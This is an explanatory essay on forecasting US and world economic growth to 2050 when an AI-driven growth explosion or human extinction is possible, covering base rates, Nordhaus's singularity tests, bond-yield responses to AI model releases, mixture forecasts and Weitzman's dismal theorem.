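Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. They disagree about which cases are comparable to a singularity. A rule attributed to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of success in the next case as (k + 1) / (n + 2), where k is the number of past successes and n is the number of past cases.

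If AI is compared with the five earlier inventions, from electric power to the internet, that left US growth close to its trend, the rule gives it a 1 in 7 chance of moving growth away from that trend. If the comparison is instead with the last 12,000 years, in which farming and industry each sped up world growth, the chance of another acceleration is about 0.025 percent a year, or 0.6 percent by 2050. If the economy doubles a similar number of times in each era of growth, as in Hanson's model, the next acceleration is already overdue.

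The 1 in 7 also depends heavily on the rule's starting assumption that every success rate is equally likely, because there are only five past cases and none was a success.

Base rates for extinction are also hard to establish. Humans have survived natural dangers for about 300,000 years, which suggests that the yearly risk from nature is tiny, but in that time they never faced machines that could outthink them. Comparing AI to a more capable species moving into a less capable one's habitat gives a much higher number, but there is no agreed list of such cases to count.

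Growth models can't settle the matter either, because their predictions contradict each other. Roodman's model puts the chance that growth will never explode at 1 in 10^69, while the model of Müller and colleagues rules out infinite income from the start. If a forecaster gives Roodman's model a 5 percent chance of being right and the other a 95 percent chance, the forecaster's probability of an explosion is 5 percent, correct to dozens of decimal places. The historical data in the two models affect that probability only by changing how much the forecaster trusts each model.

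Finally, forecasters get almost no feedback on extinction, since nobody would be left to score them if it happened, and survival would barely favour one estimate over another. The tournament's experts gave humanity a 97 percent chance of surviving to 2100, and its superforecasters gave it 99.62 percent. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1.03. If each group's estimate applied to every later period of the same length, humanity would have to survive for nearly 9,000 years before the evidence favoured the lower estimate of extinction risk by 20 to 1.

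## Do economic data and financial markets show either extreme approaching?

Both extremes might leave traces in the data beforehand. An economy approaching a singularity should start to grow faster than 2 percent a year, and investors who expect to be either very rich or dead have less reason to save. Wynne and Derr saw little empirical evidence for either outcome. That still fits the economic data, though growth figures and bond prices are poor indicators of a small chance of an extreme outcome.

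### Seven signs of a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015; journal version 2021) listed signs of an approaching singularity and looked for them in US data that ended between 2012 and 2014. In his model, machines replace people fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, and improve by 10 percent a year. Growth speeds up because machines account for a growing share of production, even though the rate of innovation stays constant, as Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out. Nordhaus uses "singularity" for growth above 20 percent a year, which the economy reaches in a simulation when capital's share of income passes about 80 percent.

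| Sign to look for | US data | Found? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts toward industries with fast productivity growth | It did not | No |
| Productivity growth rises | 1.3% a year on average since 1949, very slightly lower after 1990 | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | 1.5% a year in the 1990s, 0.5% in 2000–2012 | No |
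| The capital stock outgrows output | It grew 0.2% a year more slowly in 2000–2012 | No |
| Information technology and intellectual property take over the capital stock | From 4.6% of it in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Yes |
| Wage growth rises | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% in 2000–2013 | No |

Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive trends. Capital's share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would need more than a century to become that dominant. He warned that nobody fully understood why capital's share was rising. Part of the increase may come from housing or measurement errors.

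These results are more than a decade old, but the productivity test still seems to fail. The newsletter The Overshoot puts recent US productivity growth only slightly above its 2004–2019 trend and finds the excitement "more about expectations than what is currently visible in the hard data". Even a clear jump in productivity would not by itself show that a singularity had begun. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, recalls that output per hour grew by 3.6 percent a year during the boom that began in the mid-1990s, up from 1.7 percent. The old growth rate returned after about eight years.

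The other indicators are also far from Nordhaus's thresholds. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for US private business, capital's share of income averaged 35 percent from 1950 to 2023, and computers' share has fallen to 3.0 percent since the late 1990s.

The tests are decent evidence that no singularity was under way in the 2010s, but much weaker evidence about the 2040s. In the earlier example of machines that do research, an economy starts at 2 percent growth and reaches infinite output in year 100. After 20 years its growth rate is still only 2.5 percent, and a single good or bad decade could hide the difference. Nordhaus's model also leaves out research done by machines. If AI first speeds up its own development inside a few companies, capital's share of national income would be one of the last indicators to change.

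### Why both riches and doom should raise interest rates

Bond prices don't have this problem, because they depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using them to forecast AI. Their test relies on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation.

Someone deciding whether to save another dollar compares what it is worth now with what it will be worth later. It will be worth less later if the person is richer by then, and nothing if the person is dead. Saving is just worthwhile when

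1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ ÷ (1 − δ)

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is risk aversion and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. For small numbers this is close to

r = ρ + γg + δ

Suppose ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1. If people expect 2 percent growth and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3 percent. If they come to expect 10 percent growth, the rate rises by 8 points to 11 percent. A 1 percent yearly risk of extinction adds one more point. With γ at 2, the extra growth would add 16 points instead of 8.

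A high rate would not show which extreme investors expected, because the formula adds the two effects together, but a low rate should count against both. In the forum post that became their paper, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low and concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the economy within that time or markets were badly wrong. They have since compared countries and found that medium-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth and where growth turns out faster. Earlier studies, many using short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative relationship.

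Rates have risen since then, but by far less than 8 points. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that many estimates of the US natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. In one survey of professional forecasters, that rise reverses only about half of the earlier decline. In March 2026, Halperin, one of the test's inventors, was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

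### A small chance barely moves a bond

The 8-point figure assumes investors are sure that fast growth is starting now. If they were sure it would start in 20 years, a 30-year rate would rise by about a third as much, or 2.7 points, because the rate averages over all 30 years and growth would be fast in only the last 10.

The effect is much smaller still if investors are uncertain. A bond is worthless if it matures after humanity is extinct or when everybody already has everything. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that one of these outcomes happens within 30 years and otherwise expect life to go on as before. A 30-year bond then loses only 10 percent of its value, because its payoff is unchanged in the other 90 percent of futures. Spread over 30 years, that loss raises the annual yield by only about 0.35 percentage points.

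| Chance of either extreme within 30 years | Largest rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 points |
| 5% | 0.17 points |
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 0.96 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |

The same limit applies to 15 percent annual growth and to any other outcome in which a future dollar is worth less than a dollar today.

Low interest rates are evidence against a 50 percent chance of a singularity or extinction by the 2050s, if the theory is right and investors are well informed. They are almost no help in distinguishing a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent chance. The natural rate has moved by a percentage point since 2020 for reasons that Christensen and Rudebusch could not pin down, and a movement of that size could hide the effect of a chance of about one in four. Most published probabilities of extinction are much smaller.

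### What bonds did when new models came out

Researchers can avoid some of this noise by measuring how yields change around AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors took each release as a sign that extreme growth or extinction was closer, yields should have risen.

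Bond yields fell around AI model releases. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted at least six weeks. Most of it began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model.

To test whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year. When they measured from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, and adjusted for testing many bonds, a result this strong occurred by chance about 4 percent of the time. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13 percent, too high to rule out chance.

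The pattern is clearer when Andrews and Farboodi separate the releases by how forecasts changed. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected arrival date of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. They still fell when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three releases, though the decline was not always statistically significant.

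Taken literally, the standard theory implies that investors behind these falls held very strange beliefs. With γ at 2, each release would have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in that chance add up to 2.9 points. Investors would have had to start in 2022 believing the yearly chance was at least 2.9 percent, which is nearly 60 percent over 30 years, and then think an extreme outcome steadily less likely as AI improved. Andrews and Farboodi also find the numbers surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

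Christensen and Rudebusch also find declines, with their four estimates of the natural rate falling by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in three-day windows around AI news in the first half of the decade. The two studies are not independent, because the second follows the first in its choice of release dates. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the rise in rates since 2020 to AI.

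### Whose growth?

In the formula, g is consumption growth for the people who buy safe bonds, and they may not share in the boom. If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 2, savers who expect their own consumption to shrink by half a percent a year will accept a real rate of zero, however fast the economy is growing.

Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model along these lines, in which AI can automate most human work and wealth shifts toward people who own risky assets. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent.

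Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that bond yields fall around the release of closed models but rise around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. Perhaps investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but this is a guess, and the samples are small.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss two further possibilities. An AI boom might enrich people who save most of their income, which would increase the demand for bonds. Or faster growth might improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. They have some evidence against the second, since the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases.

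Central bankers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower the natural rate of interest. Barr raised his long-run estimate slightly because of higher productivity, expecting companies to borrow more for AI and households to save less. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, argues that AI lowers costs and inflation, which Christensen and Rudebusch take to imply a lower natural rate.

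This is the most damaging objection to the interest-rate test. If a boom could push safe rates either up or down, a low rate is weak evidence against a boom. The objection does less damage to the extinction half of the test, because no investor could spend their savings after extinction.

### Other reasons to doubt the test

People also save more when the future is uncertain, which lowers interest rates. When growth is measured in logarithms, the standard formula subtracts ½ × γ² × s² from the interest rate, where s is the standard deviation of yearly growth. If γ is 2 and s is 10 percentage points, the rate falls by 2 points. AI could easily make investors less certain about their future income, but Andrews and Farboodi find that this uncertainty explains very little of what happened around the releases in their simple model.

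Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing". In some models, growth takes the form of new kinds of products. People who expect to be able to buy a cure for ageing in 2050 have good reason to keep saving for it, even if they will be much richer by then.

Markets may also be wrong, and a mistake about a distant extreme could last. In theory, investors who spot the mistake can profit by betting against long-term bonds, and their bets correct the price. But the bet pays off only if other investors come to agree while money still matters. A trader who is right about extinction but can't persuade anyone beforehand never makes a profit. Someone who is right about a boom 25 years away may have to carry losses for two decades, and few fund managers' clients are that patient. It is harder to argue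 that bond investors ignore AI completely, because yields seem to move when new models appear.

### How much warning would there be?

If neither growth data nor bonds give early warning, researchers might watch AI progress directly. Li and colleagues model improvements to AI as arriving at random and calculate how soon an observer could tell steady progress from an approaching explosion. The observer sees every improvement, waits for a set number of them, and then decides which is happening, with at most a 5 percent chance of error in either case.

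| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average wait | Time left before the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.1 to 0.6 months |

Frequent small steps give more warning than rare big ones because observers can compare more of the gaps between improvements. Even the best case gives only ten months of warning, enough time for about three quarterly GDP reports.

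These assumptions make the acceleration easier to detect, because the observer knows the original pace of improvement and exactly how fast it would accelerate, and the acceleration starts on the first day of the record. An observer who doesn't know the original pace would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. An observer who knows nothing about the size of the acceleration can't have a reliable test, since a slight enough acceleration looks just like steady progress.

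Other assumptions also make the explosion come quickly. AI already does all the research, software quality starts out doubling every four and a half months, and r for AI research (the measure of returns to research, not the interest rate) is about 1.4. If software efficiency instead started out tripling every year, the slower pace used earlier, the times in the table would be about two thirds longer. The last assumption is that improvements are used as soon as they are found. Li and colleagues prove that in their model any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity, as Ord's argument about generation times suggests, but growth would still be explosive. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of software quality doubles roughly every six months.

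The table is therefore useful for planning, but not for predicting dates. Suppose a safety measure takes a year to put in place and must be ready in time with 95 percent probability. If improvements come as doublings, the government has to start while AI is still expected to take at least 5.6 months to double. The model begins at four and a half months, when it is already too late, so waiting for proof of an explosion would be a poor policy in a world like the model's.

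In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, futures with and without a growth explosion look alike for decades, so data from those decades would not show which one is coming.

### Theorems and GDP

The most striking recent evidence is about what AI can do. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. (Mathematicians also call this a singularity, but it is unrelated to the economic kind.) Li and colleagues report that the next month OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error.

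These results show that AI can now produce original ideas that the best human specialists had failed to find, so a forecast that relies on machines being unable to do creative research is out of date.

AI's mathematical results are limited evidence about economic growth. Mathematics is a tiny part of the economy, and by Jones and Tonetti's formula even an infinite supply of theorems would add almost nothing to GDP directly. Any large effect has to come through other research, which is often harder to test. Mathematicians need no laboratory, and computers can check many proofs automatically, but testing a new battery takes years of charging, and testing a new way to train AI requires scarce chips.

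The manuscripts also can't show whether each improvement speeds up the next. That requires knowing the times between successive improvements, and all 722 manuscripts were released on the same day. A model that suddenly becomes good enough to solve a backlog of old problems will solve many of them at once, whether or not the next model arrives any sooner.

OpenAI's figures on its own research are more direct evidence. The company reported long hours of agent work, more experiments, and more complex tasks handed over to AI. It also said that its computing power had grown over the same period and that people still had to steer the work. More computing power would increase the number of experiments even if AI did nothing to speed up research, so the figures don't show whether AI research has an r above 1.

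The new evidence therefore affects a growth forecast mainly by raising the chance that very capable AI arrives early. Economists and AI experts in the survey by Karger and colleagues already agreed on that chance. They disagreed about how such AI would affect the economy, and no theorem is evidence on that question.

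## How should a forecast combine the trend with small chances of extreme outcomes?

A forecaster who expects the trend to continue, but can't rule out an AI boom or extinction, can give each future a probability and combine them in a mixture forecast. Suppose that between 2026 and 2050 there is a 90 percent chance that GDP per capita grows at 1.9 percent a year, an 8 percent chance that it grows at 10 percent, and a 2 percent chance that humanity goes extinct, which counts as zero income.

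| Future | Probability | Income in 2050 (today = 1) | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 90% | 1.57 | 1.41 |
| Boom | 8% | 9.85 | 0.79 |
| Extinction | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | 100% | | 2.20 |

The probabilities are only an example. The most likely income and the median are both 1.57 times today's. The mean is 2.20 times today's, equivalent to steady growth of 3.3 percent a year, although none of the three futures ends at that income. More than a third of the mean comes from the boom, which has an 8 percent chance of happening.

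Extinction hardly affects the mean. Moving its 2 percent probability to the trend would raise the mean only from 2.20 to 2.23. Someone who saw only the mean would think this forecast much more optimistic than the trend, even though it includes a 2 percent chance of extinction.

If humanity survives, the average growth rate in the example is 2.6 percent a year, but mean income equals what 3.4 percent growth would produce, because compounding gives the boom more weight in mean income. A survey's average growth rate therefore can't be converted directly into an average income.

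### The cost of being wrong

The best single number depends on the penalty for error. If only an exact hit counts, the most likely value is best. If the penalty rises in proportion to the error, the median is best. If the penalty rises with the square of the error, so that one huge miss is worse than many small ones, the mean is best.

| Forecast | Chance of being exactly right | Average error | Average squared error |
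|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 (median) | 90% | 0.69 | 5.53 |
| 2.20 (mean) | 0% | 1.22 | 5.13 |

Errors in one direction may also cost more than errors in the other. An electricity company might lose far more by building too few power stations than by building too many. In the example, the best forecast jumps from 1.57 to 9.85 once each dollar of underestimate costs more than 11.5 times as much as a dollar of overestimate (92 ÷ 8). Zero is the best forecast only if a dollar of overestimate costs at least 49 times as much as a dollar of underestimate.

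The median is a good estimate of how rich a typical American will be in 2050. It is a poor guide to safety spending, for the same reason that people buy fire insurance even though the median house doesn't burn down. The mean suits an investor with small stakes in many unrelated ventures, whose good and bad luck will roughly cancel out, but humanity gets only one outcome, so its luck can't average out in this way.

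### When one outcome takes over the average

If there is any chance of infinite income, mean income is infinite. A forecaster who gives a singularity one chance in a million gets the same mean as one who is almost certain of it. Replacing infinity with a large number doesn't help much, because the forecast then depends on which number the forecaster picks. A 0.1 percent chance of a thousandfold rise in income adds about the equivalent of today's income to the mean, while the same chance of a millionfold rise adds about 1,000 times today's income.

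Economists often average the logarithm of income instead, which reduces the influence of very high values. But extinction means zero income, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of extinction makes the average minus infinity. If the forecast also includes a singularity with infinite income, the average is undefined because it adds infinity to minus infinity.

One repair is to average well-being, using a utility function with a ceiling. With risk aversion (γ) of 2, the function from Jones's model of AI and extinction is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today, and death counts as zero. If consumption grows in line with GDP per capita, the trend gives a utility of 6.36 in 2050 and the boom gives 6.90. The average is

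0.90 × 6.36 + 0.08 × 6.90 + 0.02 × 0 = 6.28

A guaranteed income of 1.39 times today's gives the same utility as the mixture. That equals growth of only 1.4 percent a year, which is less than the trend alone would provide, even though the mixture has a higher mean income. Replacing the boom with infinite income raises the equivalent guaranteed income only from 1.39 to 1.40 times today's.

This fix depends on several assumptions. If γ is 3, the equivalent income is 1.26. If γ is 1, the equivalent income is 1.60, slightly better than the trend, and infinite income would again make the average infinite. The calculation also covers only 2050, so it leaves out everything that extinction would prevent after that.

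### How often does a trend break?

The example gives the two extremes 10 percent between them. One way to check that figure is to count past breaks in the trend. If there were none in the 154 years from 1870 to 2024, Laplace's rule, which starts by treating every yearly chance of a break as equally likely, also gives the chance of at least one in the next 26. After n years without a break, the chance of at least one in the next m years is

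m / (n + m + 1) = 26 / (154 + 26 + 1) = 14%

The chance in the first year is 1 in 156, or 0.64 percent. It falls a little after each year without the event, so the total chance over 26 years is slightly lower than if the yearly chance stayed at 0.64 percent.

The answer changes a lot with the starting assumption, known as the prior, and with the stretch of history.

| Record | Breaks counted | Prior | Chance of a break in 26 years |
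|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–2024 | None | All yearly chances equally likely | 14% |
| 1870–2024 | None | Very low and very high chances more likely (Jeffreys prior) | 7.5% |
| 1870–2024 | None | As if 1,000 more quiet years had come first | 2.2% |
| 1950–2024 | None | All equally likely | 26% |
| 1870–2024 | One, the 1970s slowdown | All equally likely | 27% |
| 1500–2024 | One, the Industrial Revolution | All equally likely | 9% |
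| Last 12,000 years | Two, farming and industry | All equally likely | 0.6% |

A forecaster can't choose between these rows by arithmetic. The 14 percent base rate covers any lasting break in the trend, including a slide to 1 percent growth, so it is far too high for a singularity alone. By that standard, the example's 10 percent for the extreme outcomes is high. To defend it, a forecaster would need a specific reason to think AI differs from earlier technologies, such as the possibility that machines will do research.

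### What survivors can't learn from surviving

The same count can't measure the risk of extinction, because people can only observe a history in which humanity has survived. The rule gives a 14 percent chance of extinction by 2050 based on 154 years without one, but 0.009 percent based on all 300,000 years of human history.

If 100 civilisations each have a 1 percent chance of dying out in a century, and 100 others each have a 90 percent chance, about 99 of the first group and 10 of the second will survive. Historians in every surviving civilisation will find the same record of no extinctions, including those in the second group, who were lucky to survive.

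An outside observer could still learn something from survival, since most survivors belong to the safe group. Philosophers disagree about whether the inhabitants can validly reason the same way, because they could not have observed their own extinction. If they cannot, survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' estimate over the experts' by even less than a factor of 1.03. Evidence about extinction has to come from sources other than survival. Craters and orbits provide some for asteroids, but there is no similar record for AI.

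Economic statistics have a milder form of this problem, and economists can estimate its size. *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro 2006) counted 60 falls of at least 15 percent in GDP per capita, in 35 countries over 100 years. This implies a 1.7 percent chance per country per year, and the average fall was 29 percent. Records tend to be missing for the worst years. Indonesia's have a gap from 1942 to 1948, and Malaysia's from 1941 to 1945. In Barro's model, using only periods without disasters overestimates growth by about 0.5 percentage points a year (1.7 percent × 29 percent).

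The US trend since 1870 includes the Great Depression, so it doesn't have this particular bias. But if Barro's disaster rate still applies, a country has about a one in three chance of entering such a disaster within 24 years. A smooth line to 2050 leaves out that risk, which would exist even if AI changed nothing.

### How evidence should change the weights

Bayes' rule says how much to revise a probability after new evidence:

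new weight = old weight × chance of seeing the evidence in that future, scaled so that the weights add up to 100 percent

If AI begins to solve famous research problems, the effect on the forecast depends on why the forecaster expected trend growth. The forecaster might have expected AI to stall, or to keep improving while the economy absorbed it slowly. The next table divides the trend's 90 percent between these two explanations, with made-up chances of seeing AI solve such problems under each.

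| Future | Old weight | Chance of the evidence | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, because AI stalls | 30% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Trend, because AI spreads slowly | 60% | 90% | 81.8% |
| Boom | 8% | 90% | 10.9% |
| Extinction | 2% | 90% | 2.7% |

The evidence nearly rules out the first story, in which AI stalls, but the probability of a boom rises only from 8 to 11 percent because most of the probability the first story loses goes to the one in which AI spreads slowly. A forecaster who had given a stall no chance would not change the weights, because the evidence, however astonishing, would be equally likely in every remaining future.

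Economic growth would be much stronger evidence. Suppose GDP per capita then grows by more than 5 percent a year for three years. If the chance of this is 2 percent under either trend scenario, 50 percent in a boom and 20 percent on the way to extinction, the probability of a boom rises from 11 to 71 percent. The probability of extinction rises from 2.7 to 7 percent, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

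Years without acceleration are also evidence. If the chance of seeing no acceleration by 2030 is 95 percent on the trend and 60 percent in the other two futures, then seeing none by that date lowers the probability of the boom from 8 percent to about 5 percent. A forecaster who raises that probability after every breakthrough but never lowers it after a year without acceleration isn't following Bayes' rule.

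Treating related pieces of evidence as independent can make a forecast far too confident. A forecaster might think that each of the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 was 1.1 times as likely in a boom as on the trend. Multiplying these 722 factors together gives nearly 10^30, which would make almost any forecaster nearly certain of a boom. But the same model wrote all the manuscripts, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 722.

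### The dismal theorem

The most famous argument in economics about tiny chances of disaster comes from climate change. In a standard model, people know how uncertain future consumption is, and very bad outcomes are so unlikely that they hardly affect the average. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) instead assumes that people have to estimate the uncertainty from limited data. The chance of an extreme outcome then falls much more slowly as the outcome gets worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail.

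When γ is 2, an extra dollar becomes 7.4 times as valuable each time consumption is cut to about 37 percent of its previous level. With a fat tail, each further cut is less likely than the last, but the proportional drop in probability keeps shrinking. Eventually the value of a dollar rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of a guaranteed future dollar is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes the problem. Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem.

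The same mathematics affects ordinary income forecasts, even with no AI scenario in the model. If an economist uses the textbook method with bell-shaped shocks to estimate both the average and the variability of log income growth from a limited record, mean future income is also infinite, though the median stays finite.

To get a usable answer, Weitzman sets a lowest level of consumption, at which people die. He links it to λ, the value of survival as a multiple of consumption. With γ at 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a chance q of death is

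1 − 1 / (1 + q × λ)

| Value of survival (λ) | Share worth giving up to avoid a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |

The first row uses Jones's value for a year of life, so the payment it shows is annual. Weitzman uses 100 as a rough value for a whole life and 1,000 as an example for civilisation. The result is no longer infinite, but it now depends on a number nobody knows, and Weitzman's main point still holds.

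### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replies that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. According to the draft *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), utility has to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the tail has to be fat enough relative to the level of risk aversion.

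He rejects the first condition with an example. Suppose deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original utility function, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^20, or far smaller, but real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinous.

For the second condition, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. In his simplified version, the expected loss is infinite only if γ is greater than 1 plus a number that measures how quickly falls become rarer as they get larger. He estimated that number at 4.2 for all disasters and settled on a round figure of 3, so γ would have to be above 4. He considers that higher than people's normal risk aversion.

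This reassurance weakens for falls of more than 70 percent, where Nordhaus's own estimate is 2.4 and the threshold drops to 3.4. Barro uses a γ of 3 or 4 to explain share prices, so this threshold is within the range economists use. However, the most extreme observations all come from Liberia, and one country's collapse is weak evidence about the whole world. Nordhaus concludes that nobody has yet found a case where the theorem clearly applies, but that tail events can still matter enormously.

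In the same symposium, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details, which narrows his dispute with Nordhaus. Nordhaus is right that economists don't have to accept an infinite loss, but a finite answer can still depend heavily on assumptions about the worst cases, as Weitzman argued.

### What carries over to AI

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible catastrophes, but he considered climate change more worrying, based partly on "raw intuition". Nordhaus's list included "robotic enslavement".

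Weitzman judged other dangers by how much people know about them. Astronomers know a lot about asteroid orbits and past collisions. He worried less about genetically modified crops because nature has already tried countless combinations of genes. By this test, AI looks more like climate change, since there is no record of machines that outthink people.

The infinite loss doesn't apply to extinction, which is a single outcome. Once an economist puts a finite value on survival, a 2 percent chance of extinction has a finite expected loss. That loss can still be very large, and it depends on the same unknown λ.

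Nordhaus notes that if no policy could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, their probability should not affect what governments do. Likewise, the chance that AI causes extinction matters for a decision only to the extent that the decision can change it. Estimates of the right safety budget therefore depend heavily on how effectively spending reduces the risk.

Barro shows how a small probability can matter without infinities. Shares have historically returned about 7 percentage points a year more than safe government bills. When γ, which measures risk aversion, is 4, a standard model without disasters explains only 0.16 points of this gap. Adding the 1.7 percent yearly chance of disaster raises the figure to 3.6 points, or 5.4 when companies have a typical amount of debt. When γ is 3, the figure with debt is only 2.4 points, so the explanation depends on people being quite averse to risk.

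A disaster lowers well-being more than a boom of equal size raises it. If relative risk aversion (γ) is 4, an extra dollar is worth 3.9 times as much after consumption falls 29 percent, but only 0.36 times as much after it rises 29 percent. After a 64 percent fall, the largest in Barro's data, it is worth about 60 times as much. A forecaster who cares about well-being should therefore put more effort into estimating the chance of disaster than the exact size of a boom.

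Barro estimated his disaster probabilities from 60 past events, but any probability of AI extinction is a judgement. Countries also partly recovered from past disasters, and Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues find in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* that they regained about half of the consumption they had lost. Extinction would be permanent, so data on past disasters can't show how bad it would be.

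### Does weak evidence justify a weight near zero?

Wynne and Derr give the extremes little weight because there is little empirical evidence for them. The best argument for leaving such outcomes out entirely is that they can dominate any forecast. Adding a 0.1 percent chance of a millionfold increase in income raises the mean in the example from about 2 to about 1,000, and no data can prove the addition wrong. The forecast then depends mostly on how extreme an outcome the forecaster imagines. Other people can at least check a forecast that leaves out everything without solid evidence.

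But leaving an outcome out is also a judgement about its probability, because the forecast then treats it as impossible. Weitzman objects to the habit of setting small, imprecise probabilities "precisely to 0". Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, because zero times anything is zero. Three years of growth above 5 percent would leave a zero chance of a boom unchanged. With the chances used earlier, they would raise a 0.1 percent chance to about 2.4 percent, and an 8 percent chance to about two thirds.

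A lack of evidence also counts against an outcome only if the evidence should have appeared by now. Growth figures and bond prices would look much the same today whether the chance of an extreme outcome by 2050 was 1 percent or 5 percent. Finding no sign of one in these data is therefore a reason to stay close to the starting estimate, and can't justify cutting it from a few percent to nearly zero.

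It is better to limit the influence of extreme outcomes than to leave them out of a forecast. A ceiling on utility stops extremely high incomes from dominating a decision. In the example, even a 0.1 percent chance of infinite income adds at most 0.007 to an average utility of 6.28. Probabilities must also add up to 100 percent, so adding a scenario reduces the weight left for the others. The influence of the downside is harder to control because there is no agreed limit on the value of survival.

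Weak evidence supports giving extreme outcomes a low weight, but that weight could still be several percent. A weight near zero is a much more confident claim and would need a good argument that extreme outcomes can't happen soon. Wynne and Derr don't need that claim for their main forecast, because the median stays near the trend whether extreme outcomes get 1 percent or 10 percent.

### A line, a set of scenarios or a distribution

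Forecasters could present the mixture in three ways.

| Practice | What readers would see | What they couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Trend line alone | Income reaches 1.57 times today's | Whether the forecaster considered anything else |
| Separate scenarios | Lines ending at 1.57, 9.85 and zero | How likely each one is |
| Full distribution | Every outcome with its probability | How much of it is guesswork |

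A trend line is easy to check against later data, and it is enough for someone who only needs the median. Separate scenarios show what could cause each future and what might follow. But the lines on a chart all look equally prominent, so an outcome with a 2 percent chance can look as likely as one with a 90 percent chance. The Dallas chart has this problem, although its text says which lines deserve little weight.

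A full distribution contains the most information, but the usual summaries of it can leave out the extreme outcomes. In the example, the 10th and 90th percentiles are both 1.57, because the boom and extinction both lie outside that range. A 95 percent range runs from 1.57 to 9.85 and still leaves out extinction.

A realistic distribution would also include ordinary uncertainty about the trend. If average trend growth could easily be one percentage point higher or lower, income in 2050 would range from about 1.24 to 1.99 times today's without any help from AI. Spreading the trend's 90 percent probability over a bell curve of that width raises the overall median from 1.57 to about 1.60. A household or pension fund would probably find this uncertainty more useful to know about than the extremes.

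The survey by Karger and colleagues comes closest to a good compromise because it gives a probability and a growth forecast for each scenario, and readers can substitute their own probabilities. But it leaves out extinction. A forecaster could add it by stating the chance of extinction separately and giving the range of incomes only for futures in which people survive. In the example, the forecast would be a 2 percent chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, about a 92 percent chance of trend growth and an 8 percent chance of a boom.
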